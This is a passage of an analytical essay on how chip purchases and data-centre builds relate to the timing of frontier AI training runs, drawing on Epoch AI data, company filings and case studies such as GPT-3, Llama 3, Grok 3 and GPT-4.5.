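Labs may now be using big clusters to finish training sooner rather than to train bigger models. In May 2026, Lockwood wrote that, in data he had examined on a couple of dozen production training runs, developers seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days, where they might once have trained enormous ones for weeks or months.

He expected this for practical reasons. A month's work on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000 and costs roughly the same. The shorter run spares engineers weeks of night shifts. If training goes wrong, the lab can also discover after a few hours, rather than a few weeks, that the model has become useless. Sevilla and colleagues had predicted something similar for labs that rent a small part of a cloud company's capacity. Because prices fall over time, a renter does best to wait until close to its deadline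 and then use many chips briefly.

Lockwood's data show that short production runs exist and that several developers or teams probably find them practical, but not how common such runs are across the industry. He wrote that he "happened to have" the data, so the sample was not random, and he described his wider account as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. Even if a random sample of 24 runs included no long ones, about 12% of all runs could still last for months.

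Counting runs is also a poor way to learn about the largest ones. A single 90-day run on 100,000 chips uses as much chip time as 900 one-day runs on 10,000 chips. A lab could do hundreds of short runs in a year and still use most of its training compute on a single long run, which might easily be absent from a couple of dozen records.

If Lockwood is right about the direction, obtaining hardware takes up even more of the time between a purchase and a finished model. A report that a lab has "started training" on a new cluster also becomes less informative, because almost every new cluster will host some training within days of opening, and most of those jobs will be far from the frontier.

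### When chips set the pace

These calculations assume that the lab is ready to train and lacks only the machine. On the August call, NVIDIA said this was true of the leading labs, and that their growth was "limited by compute", not by technology or demand. NVIDIA sells compute and would be expected to think so, but it also reported that cloud companies were using all the NVIDIA chips they had. It would also be odd for labs to sign such expensive contracts if they had plenty of spare capacity.

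A general shortage of compute need not delay the next big training run. Labs divide their chips among training, experiments and inference, and a lab can start a record run without buying more chips by moving some to training from the other uses. Epoch AI expected that the leading labs could keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two in this way, even if purchases slowed.

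The hardware constraint is easier to see at Chinese labs because export controls limit what they can buy. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, July 2026) described a report that the Beijing company Moonshot wanted more chips for a model significantly larger than its recently launched Kimi K3. Moonshot apparently had a successor in mind before it had the hardware to train one. In this situation, a purchase would make a training run considerably more likely.

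Four months later, Moonshot risked losing access to chips. A US rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting NVIDIA hardware. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost this access entirely.

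The report is a forecast from people who may have wanted to influence policy, and Moonshot had not yet lost all its access. But it gives an idea of how a lab sees its own dependence on chips. Suppose half of the usual six-month gap is work that needs the overseas machines, and the rest would take just as long without them. For the gap to reach twelve months, the first half would have to grow from three months to nine, which would happen if Moonshot lost two-thirds of its compute. Adding chips would change the gap less. Tripling Moonshot's present compute would cut those three months to one, and the whole gap from six months to four.

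Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but it was already running late. According to one of the newspaper's sources, this was partly because American companies had improved their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. More chips would not have solved that problem. The new limits on compute could delay the launch further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, so even a lab short of compute can release a new model.

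### A deal signed in December 2026

For a company that signed a deal on December 5, 2026, six months would end on June 5, 2027. The table uses Epoch AI's lead times and adds one or two months to test the cluster and adapt the training software. The added time is an assumption, and a team new to the hardware could need longer.

| What the buyer signs for | Hardware ready | Earliest start of a large run |
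| --- | --- | --- |
| A working cluster that another user is giving up | Within weeks | January 2027 |
| New chips for a finished building | About June 2027 | July or August 2027 |
| New chips and a new data centre | December 2027 to December 2028 | Early 2028 to early 2029 |
| A gigawatt site with its own power supply | December 2028 to December 2029 | Early 2029 to early 2030 |

Only the first kind of deal allows an imminent run with time to spare, and such deals should be rare while cloud companies have no idle chips. A buyer with a finished building would narrowly miss the deadline at the usual pace. The buyer could meet the deadline with a priority allocation, or by matching xAI's 122 days, which would make the cluster ready in early April. Because sites open in stages, a buyer in the last two rows might also start some months earlier in its first building.

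Training could therefore plausibly start anywhere from January 2027 to about early 2030, or in 2031 or later if the project is as slow as Hyperion. Most of that range comes from differences in buildings, power and delivery dates, which buyers often leave out of their announcements. Pretraining would then probably take between a few days and nine months.

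## Comparing the dates of large clusters and large training runs

Lead times and arithmetic leave a range of several years for when a run might start. Historical data could narrow that range by showing how long labs have usually waited between opening a large cluster and starting a large run. Epoch AI keeps public datasets of clusters and models, which researchers have compared. The datasets are much more useful for tracking the growth of clusters and runs than for determining which run followed which cluster.

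### Epoch AI's cluster dataset

When it opens, a cluster normally needs at least 1% of the theoretical speed of the largest known cluster to enter the dataset, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025). An upgrade gets its own record if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. Separate records for upgrades are useful because a lab that doubles an old cluster, like one that builds a new site, may be preparing for a training run.

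Of the 482 records that Epoch AI describes, 99% have a first operational date and 89% have a number of chips. Only 17% include a publicly reported power figure and 6% a reported cost, so Epoch AI calculates most of those values from the chips. Users are listed in 59% of the records, and the listed user is often the owner. Many of the blanks are probably in the records of Chinese clusters, from which Epoch AI removes identifying details. No field gives the date the owner ordered the chips, so the dataset can't show how long a buyer waited for them.

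The operational dates are less reliable than their 99% coverage suggests. Many are too late, but some may be too early. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that owners sometimes announce a system before anyone can use it.

The dataset covered about 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025. Coverage varied widely by company, with about 43% of Meta's chips included, less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and none of Apple's chips. Companies often keep their clusters secret or publicise only the largest. Most purchases are therefore missing, including an unknown number that were not followed by a large training run.

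### How large the clusters were compared with the runs

Pilz and colleagues compared the largest company-owned clusters with the largest training runs from 2019 to 2025. To estimate when each run started, they subtracted its length from the model's publication date. Where the developer had not disclosed the length, they estimated it from the trend among other large models. They then calculated how fast a cluster each run would have needed by dividing its training compute by its length, assuming 40% utilisation.

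For example, if a model was published on June 30 after a 90-day run, the method would give a start date of April 1. But if the lab spent four months on post-training and safety tests before publication, the run started around December 1. A four-month error matters a great deal when "imminent" means within six months.

Throughout the period, the largest clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. The required speed grew 3.4-fold a year and cluster speed grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Runs also grew 1.4-fold longer each year. Multiplying this by the 3.0-fold growth in cluster speed gives 4.2, which matches an earlier estimate of the annual growth in compute for the largest models.

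If clusters triple in speed every year, a tenfold lead takes about 25 months to build up. So some company had a fast enough cluster roughly two years before each record run began. The wait may have been shorter, because Pilz and colleagues counted each cluster's highest speed in 32-, 16- or 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but 8-bit training was not widespread in the early 2020s. Halving the lead to fivefold would cut the wait to about 18 months. The largest cluster also often belonged to a different company from the one that trained the largest model, and a lab needs some of its capacity for experiments. Even so, the existence of a big enough cluster was a poor sign that a record run was about to start.

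The similar growth rates are not evidence about timing. If every run had started a year later, the speed needed would still have grown 3.4-fold a year and the two trends would have looked just as parallel, but the clusters' lead would have been more than thirtyfold instead of tenfold. Any two quantities that grow exponentially at similar rates appear to move together on a chart, whether or not one triggers the other.

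A better test would match each model to the cluster that trained it and compare their dates. Pilz and colleagues tried this for the 25 largest known training runs and found a possible cluster for 12 of them. Three of those matches were plausible but unconfirmed. For three more, the only evidence of the cluster was a report about the training run itself, so those cases could never show a cluster without a run. Of the remaining six, Pilz and colleagues assign only xAI's Grok-3 to a single cluster without a "likely" or "presumably". None of Anthropic's three models on the list had a match. Six cases, three of them Meta models from the same pair of clusters, are far too few to estimate a typical lag.

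Some runs may not match any single cluster, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses, and the dataset lists each campus as a separate cluster.

### The record since 2024

Epoch AI has since replaced the cluster dataset with a database of data centres, which it compiles from satellite images and permits. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

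The largest sites have kept growing at about the earlier pace. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the size of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with 1.5 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

The largest known training run, however, has hardly grown. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Between February 2025 and May 2026, the largest site grew from 200,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents. If training compute had continued to grow fivefold a year, the largest run would have become more than seven times as large over the same period.

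Developers now publish fewer details about training, so there have probably been larger runs with no public estimate. Developers may also have used the new capacity for shorter runs, experiments or inference. Forecasters cannot distinguish these explanations using public data, so they cannot reliably check whether the big sites of 2025 led promptly to record runs.

Today's sites are large enough to finish even a record-size run quickly. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about ten days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's much smaller Fairwater Atlanta site could already do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month. An owner with this much capacity can start a large run at almost any time, without waiting for the next hardware delivery.

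New records in single-site capacity have also become too frequent to be a useful signal. Epoch AI recorded eight between August 11, 2024 and May 28, 2026, and the longest gap between them was 168 days. A researcher who looked back six months from any training run that started in that period would therefore have found a new record, even if labs had picked their start dates at random.

Looking only at the sites each lab uses would be more informative, but a site's user can change. Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 on every date back to September 2024, although xAI trained Grok-3 there. Matching models to sites from that table would therefore credit Anthropic with hardware that xAI was using at the time.

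### From total compute to a yearly count

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, set out to forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds that governments use in regulation. Their method does not depend on matching models to clusters:

1. They projected the total compute available for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
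2. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They assumed that the largest run would take somewhere between about 5% and 50% of the year's training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
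5. They drew models at random from each size range until its compute ran out, counted those above each threshold, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

The training share in the second step is especially uncertain. Kumar and Manning noted that another model, from Epoch AI, put it at 90% in 2024.

The table compares their cumulative forecasts with Epoch AI's list of large models, whose newest entries date from mid-2025. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

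| Training compute | Forecast, end of 2025 | Forecast, end of 2026 | Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 33, with 22 more that Epoch AI could not rule out |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 2 with a numerical estimate |

The forecast for the lower threshold was close. Its median for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and a steady increase to 45 by the end of 2025 would have reached 34 by mid-2025, compared with 33 on the list. But the list is partly guesswork. Epoch AI calls only nine of the 33 entries high-precision and ten speculative. When it infers a model's compute from benchmark scores, it is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move several models across the threshold.

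For the higher threshold, Grok 4 brings the known total to three, which just reaches the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. The true number could be higher, because eight models on the list have no numerical estimate. The list is too old to test the forecast for the end of 2026.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This was a fairly easy test, since they had used data from those years to build the method.

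Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar numbers with a different method. It projected the cost, hardware and length of the largest run, then estimated how many other models would come near it. The median forecast was about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The 2027 figure ranged from about 10 in the less optimistic scenario to about 80 in the more optimistic one. The agreement is encouraging, but both forecasts used the same database of notable models, so they would share any errors in it.

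### Why a yearly total does not date a run

These studies suggest that the world's stock of compute helps to predict how many runs above a fixed size will happen in a year. A frontier run, however, is defined relative to the largest run at the time. In Kumar and Manning's model, extra hardware mostly makes frontier runs larger rather than more frequent. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with almost no change from 2025 to 2028, even though total compute grew about fourfold each year.

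Even a perfect forecast of the yearly total would be little help in predicting when one lab will start a run. Suppose 15 such runs will start in a year, and each is equally likely to come from any of ten labs and to start at any time. A particular lab then has about a 53% chance of starting at least one within six months. If we count only runs within a factor of about three of the largest, the median forecast is roughly seven a year, and the chance falls to about 30%. Neither estimate uses information about chip purchases, so a chip deal would not change it.

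A single purchase also adds little to the world's stock of AI compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the stock as of January 2026, and a purchase of 100,000 H100s would have added about 0.7% to it. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 17 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. If the number of such models rose in proportion to the stock, the purchase would add about a tenth of a model across the industry over the year. For a small lab, however, the same purchase might multiply its compute tenfold and make its first large run possible, an effect that doesn't show up in the global figures.

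Undisclosed purchases make it hard to estimate the likelihood ratio for a purchase from past cases, and the disclosed purchases may be a biased sample. If labs tend to announce a deal when they have a big project to promote, disclosed purchases will look more closely tied to training runs than purchases in general are.

Newer data on individual labs may help a little. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented estimates of how much compute five leading developers use, including capacity they rent from others, which avoids some of the confusion between owners and users. But the estimates for individual labs are year-end figures, so they could show that a lab's compute tripled during 2026 but not whether it started a training run in March or October.

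## What purchased chips are used for

Even an outsider who knew the day a lab's new chips arrived would have to guess what the lab did with them. There are six main uses, and they need very different networks:

| Use | What the chips do | Network needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | Run finished models for customers and the lab's own staff | Small groups of chips at any site |
| Experiments | Train small and medium-sized models to compare designs | Tens to a few thousand chips per job |
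| Generating training data | Run existing models to write text, problems and solutions for the next one | Same as inference |
| Post-training | Generate attempts at tasks, then update the model | Fast links for the updates, slower ones for the attempts |
| Final pretraining | Train the base of a model meant for release | Often tens of thousands of closely joined chips |
| Rental | Whatever the tenant wants | Depends on the tenant |

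Labs can also move work between chips. According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent years building software that assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD chips at several cloud companies. A lab with such software might buy chips to serve customers and train on the older chips this frees, or train on the new chips and serve customers with the older ones.

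### The share that goes to final runs

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) that year and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, or 10% of R&D compute spending and 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D money paid for experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models.

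GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, probably accounted for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million, or about 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending.

These figures are rough. The spending data come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years, and it left out the inference Microsoft ran on OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own products.

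A training run that accounts for a small share of a lab's spending in a year can still use a large share of its chips for a few months. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At a constant growth rate, it would have had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training GPT-4.5. The run would have occupied between a fifth and a half of those chips. A lab might therefore buy a cluster mainly because one run needs that many chips at once, then use it for other things for most of its life.

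The newest comparable estimate covers two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.AI, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of the final run for each released model from its training compute, the speed of the chips, an assumed utilisation and a rental price. It compares each company's spending over a year with the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for most of the work on a model before releasing it.

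| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

"Final run" here includes post-training as well as pretraining, so the share for pretraining alone is smaller. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for its video model Hailuo 02. Excluding training for all Hailuo models lowers the figure to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

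Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders and skip some of the experiments. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.AI does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. If the idea is right, a company like SSI, which is pursuing its own research direction and has less to copy, may spend a smaller share on final runs.

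Final runs also get more computation out of each dollar than experiments, which leave chips idle between jobs and while engineers fix bugs. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 30% utilisation, while everything else reached 15%, final runs would account for about 18% of the FLOP, nearly twice their share of spending.

Higher spending on compute doesn't always lead to a larger final training run. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Yet the final run for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

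### Chips outside the frontier labs

Many chips never reach a frontier lab. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was about 10–15%.

The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company had disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Google and Meta own far more chips than their labs use. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using its Gemini models, and Meta needs many of its GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's first guess was that each lab used about half of its parent company's compute. Smaller developers, people running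 freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics probably accounted for much of the world's remaining compute.

To work out these shares, Epoch AI first had to allow for chips that buyers had not yet installed. Suppliers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. So between a fifth and two-fifths of the AI computing power sold by then may not have been running yet. The proportion is this high because sales were growing so fast that many of the chips had been sold only a few months earlier.

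Installation time varies by company and has been shrinking for at least one. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it needed only weeks. But a supplier can record a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, for example when it sells chips to a firm that assembles servers. Sales figures can therefore run months ahead of usable compute even when installation is quick.

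If the five labs use half of the world's compute and each uses 7% of its share for final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs take about 3.5% of the total. A training run is a much more likely use of purchased chips when the buyer is a frontier lab than when it is a random buyer, but even a frontier lab will usually use most of the chips for something else.

### Anthropic's filing

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure, in the version of its IPO prospectus filed on November 2, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected compute payments.

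Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. At that rate, $895.4 billion would last more than 22 years. In the October version of the prospectus, Forlini found $417 billion of commitments starting in 2026 or 2027, some lasting 20 years, and at least $125 billion more starting between 2028 and 2031. Commitments this large show that Anthropic expects to need a lot of compute for many years, but they are hardly evidence of when its next training run will happen.

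Some of the new capacity will replace compute that Anthropic already uses. The company blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term computing contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. It plans to replace these contracts with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, including data centres that partners will build and run for it. An outsider could mistake a new long-term contract for a major expansion when part of it only lowers the price of existing work.

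Anthropic's accounts also give a rough idea of how it divides compute between customers and research. In the first half of 2026, its cost of revenue, or what it spent to serve customers, was $2.4 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). If the whole cost of revenue was compute, serving customers took about 27% of the total. OpenAI's share for inference in 2024 was almost the same, at 26%.

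The other 73%, or about $6.5 billion, probably went mostly to research and training. If final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, Anthropic spent roughly $0.6–1.5 billion on them in six months. But the company may count some inference, such as serving free Claude users, under other headings, which would leave less for research. The further $9.7 billion that Kahn describes as compute for developing future models can't all be compute, since it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute expense. It is probably the whole R&D budget, including salaries.

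Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts were probably not all for serving customers either. Serving customers cost about 15% of revenue in the first half of the year. At that rate, it would have cost about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion. According to Sacra, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of this short-term compute that quarter. Unless serving's share of revenue roughly doubled, at least some of the $5 billion paid for research or training, or freed other chips for that work.

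Short-term contracts are also a better clue to timing than the $895 billion, because a lab that pays extra for machines it can use now presumably has work for them now, though that work could be experiments rather than a frontier training run. Outsiders learned of the third-quarter contracts only in November, so the contracts were of little use for predicting a run that started in the summer.

### Renting out Colossus

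xAI built its Colossus clusters for its own Grok models, but a competitor now uses much of the capacity. From May to October 2026, Anthropic made a series of deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as Forlini reported from Anthropic's prospectus. By May 20, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

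At $15 billion a year, rent from May 2026 to the end of 2029 would total about $55 billion, less than half of $120.5 billion. So after the first deal, Anthropic must have agreed to rent considerably more capacity or to pay more for it.

A forecaster can't assume that the company buying a cluster will use it to train its own models. SpaceX might order another 100,000 chips to train a new Grok model, or because it has promised the capacity to Anthropic. In the second case, Anthropic could use the chips to answer questions from Claude's users, and the order would not be evidence of a training run at either company. Anthropic also gained access to one of the world's largest clusters without buying any chips. The machines were already in service, so it could have started a large run there within weeks.

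Colossus also shows how quickly the use of a cluster can change. When xAI agreed to rent out Colossus 1, the cluster was less than two years old, and the company was expanding Colossus 2. A lab can buy a cluster for one training run and rent it out after moving its training to newer hardware, which makes a large purchase less risky.

### Whether the gigawatts form one cluster

Most of the capacity in announced totals such as "ten gigawatts" will probably never form a single training system. The ten gigawatts in OpenAI's 2025 letter of intent with NVIDIA, for example, were a total for all the data centres that the partnership would equip.

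Labs also have little reason to put all their compute in one place, because they can run inference and most experiments at many sites, wherever they find power and a finished building. OpenAI used to rely on Microsoft's data centres for inference. It is now adding capacity through other partners, so more of its announced compute has to go to serving users.

A lab's choice of sites is some evidence of its plans. A lab that intended to use five gigawatts for one training run would want as much of that power as possible at one site, because researchers could then try training methods that need constant communication between all the chips. If it instead signs for five one-gigawatt sites in different states, it probably isn't planning such a run, at least for those chips.

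Chips at distant sites could still be used for a single training run, because fast cables can join the sites. In ordinary pretraining, each group of chips processes different data and calculates corrections to the model's weights. The groups then average their corrections before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion weights, at four bytes per correction, each set of corrections is 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. Sending that in one second takes about the full capacity of one good pair of optical fibres, and cables over land can contain hundreds of fibres. A model ten times as large would need about ten pairs, which is harder to arrange at short notice but still possible.

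Post-training can run over even slower connections. In reinforcement learning, chips at many sites can generate attempts at tasks and send back only the text and scores, while one central cluster updates the model. The central cluster has to send out new weights occasionally, but the other sites don't need to exchange corrections at every step. If post-training's share of compute keeps growing, a large run will depend less on a single giant site.

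However, a network that lets every chip at a huge site work on the same job is expensive, and a buyer who wanted the chips only for inference could do without most of it. If connecting a whole gigawatt site added even 5% to the $40 billion cost of its Vera Rubin systems, the buyer would spend $2 billion on networking that inference hardly needs. Few companies would spend that much unless they intended to run large synchronous jobs, in which all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next.

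A cluster's design is better evidence of its purpose than its size in gigawatts. A site with 100,000 chips on one fast network was probably built for large training runs, while the same chips in 20 unconnected buildings probably were not. But a cloud company might install a fast network to attract tenants who train models, without knowing who they will be. A lab might install one to keep the option of a large run, or for a run planned two years ahead. The network is therefore better evidence of whether the owner wants to do large runs than of when one will start. The announcements of the SSI and Thinking Machines deals did not describe the network.

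### Dividing up a gigawatt

Suppose an established lab buys one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, or about 350,000 GPUs. The table shows one possible split of their time over the first full year of operation. Serving customers takes 30%, slightly more than at OpenAI in 2024 or Anthropic in early 2026. Final pretraining and post-training together take 10% of the total, or 18% of R&D time, which is within the range Denain and Wu found. The other shares are guesses, since no lab publishes such a breakdown.

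| Use | Share of chip time | Average number of GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference for customers | 30% | 105,000 |
| Experiments and unreleased models | 35% | 122,500 |
| Generating training data | 10% | 35,000 |
| Post-training of released models | 5% | 17,500 |
| Final pretraining | 5% | 17,500 |
| Rental to others | 10% | 35,000 |
| Faults, repairs and gaps between jobs | 5% | 17,500 |

If pretraining gets 5% of the year's chip time and the lab puts it all into one 90-day run, that run can use about 71,000 GPUs, a fifth of the purchase. If each GPU is twice as fast as the Blackwell chips in the earlier example and utilisation is 40%, the run would use about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. A gigawatt of chips can therefore support a very large run even if 95% of their time goes to other work.

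The result depends heavily on the buyer. A startup with no customers could spend 15% of the time on final pretraining and do a run three times as large. A lab that bought the gigawatt only to serve users would do no pretraining on it.

The 71,000 GPUs would draw about 200 megawatts, so the lab could begin the run once a fifth of its one-gigawatt order was working. Or it could do the run on 142,000 Blackwell chips it already had and use the whole new gigawatt for its customers.

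## Hardware that came before a visible model launch

In five cases since 2020, outsiders know a fair amount about both a large machine and the model trained on it. All five ended in a release, so they can't show how often a hardware purchase leads to one. But they give some idea of how long the wait between hardware and release has been, and how much outsiders could see at the time.

### Microsoft's 2020 supercomputer and GPT-3

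In July 2019, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and that the two companies would build AI supercomputers together. They gave no size or completion date for the machines. On May 19, 2020, at its developer conference, Microsoft revealed that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, then the largest language model, nine days later. On June 11 it opened the model to a limited group of outside developers, according to the timeline in Thompson's *GPT 6* (2026).

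OpenAI had almost certainly finished training GPT-3 before Microsoft announced the machine, even though the announcement came three weeks before the model's launch. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100 chips, which have a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them at 40% utilisation would have needed about a week. That would have left two days before the paper's release to test the model on more than two dozen datasets and write 75 pages. OpenAI also wrote that it had used only part of a Microsoft cluster, so training would have taken longer than a week. It did not name the cluster, so some of the training may have happened on an earlier machine.

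The July 2019 announcement probably came before GPT-3's training, but nothing in the announced terms would have helped a forecaster tell whether a launch was one year away or three. Almost eleven months passed before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model.

### Meta's 350,000 H100s and Llama 3

On January 18, 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would have about 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year and that it was already training Llama 3. Meta released the first two Llama 3 models on April 18 and a much larger version in July.

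Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 was trained on around 20,000 GPUs, about 6% of Meta's 350,000-chip target. Meta owned these GPUs and had presumably installed most of them before January, so it could probably have released Llama 3 on the same date even if it had cancelled the rest of the order. A forecaster who took the 350,000 chips as a sign of a coming model would have been right for the wrong reason, since the useful evidence in Zuckerberg's message was his remark about training.

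The new chips mattered more for the next generation, Llama 4. In October 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta was training it on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. The first Llama 4 models came out in April 2025, nearly 15 months after he announced the target.

### Colossus and Grok 3

xAI first tried to arrange the training of Grok 3 through Oracle's cloud business. According to Epoch AI, it then decided to acquire the hardware itself so that it could train and release the model sooner. The plan for a site in Memphis became public on June 5, 2024, when construction was about a month old.

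Musk announced on July 22 that xAI had begun training on 100,000 H100s. NVIDIA later said this was 19 days after the first rack arrived. But on September 2, Musk wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online that weekend, so the July jobs were probably tests, or an early part of the run on whatever chips were ready.

The estimated training time also suggests that most of the training happened after the later date, September 2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 133 days at 40% utilisation. A run starting on September 2 would therefore end in mid-January. Musk said in early January that pretraining was complete, and xAI was adding chips by then, which would have saved some time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate probably relies on some of the same public statements. xAI released Grok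 3 on February 17, 2025, about six weeks after pretraining ended.

Of the five cases, Colossus is closest to what people imagine when they hear about a chip purchase. A company bought the chips for a particular model, installed them, trained the model and released it within nine months. Unusually, outsiders had also been told the site, the number of chips, the name of the model and roughly when training began. Even so, Musk expected Grok 3 by the end of 2024, and it came out about seven weeks after that.

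### Microsoft's next machine and GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a Microsoft cluster of about 25,000 A100s. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had built a much larger successor, which Lockwood describes as designed specifically to train the model after GPT-4. A week later, on May 28, OpenAI wrote that it had recently begun training its next frontier model. The public learned of the new cluster only after it was built, so outsiders had no purchase date to count from.

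OpenAI did not name that model, but it was probably GPT-4.5, which came out nine months later, on February 27, 2025. If Epoch AI is right that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, and it began shortly before OpenAI's statement, it ended between late August and early November 2024. Post-training, testing and other preparation would then have taken roughly four to six months.

OpenAI had waited that long before. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, so even an outsider who knew when GPT-4's training ended would have waited about seven months for its release. For GPT-5.5, by contrast, Thompson puts the end of training in March 2026, and OpenAI released it on April 23.

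OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 from outside developers, announcing the retirement in April 2025 and ending their access in July. Anyone who expected the machine to lead to a large training run and a release was right, but nothing about the hardware indicated that the model would be a disappointment.

### Abilene and GPT-6 Astra

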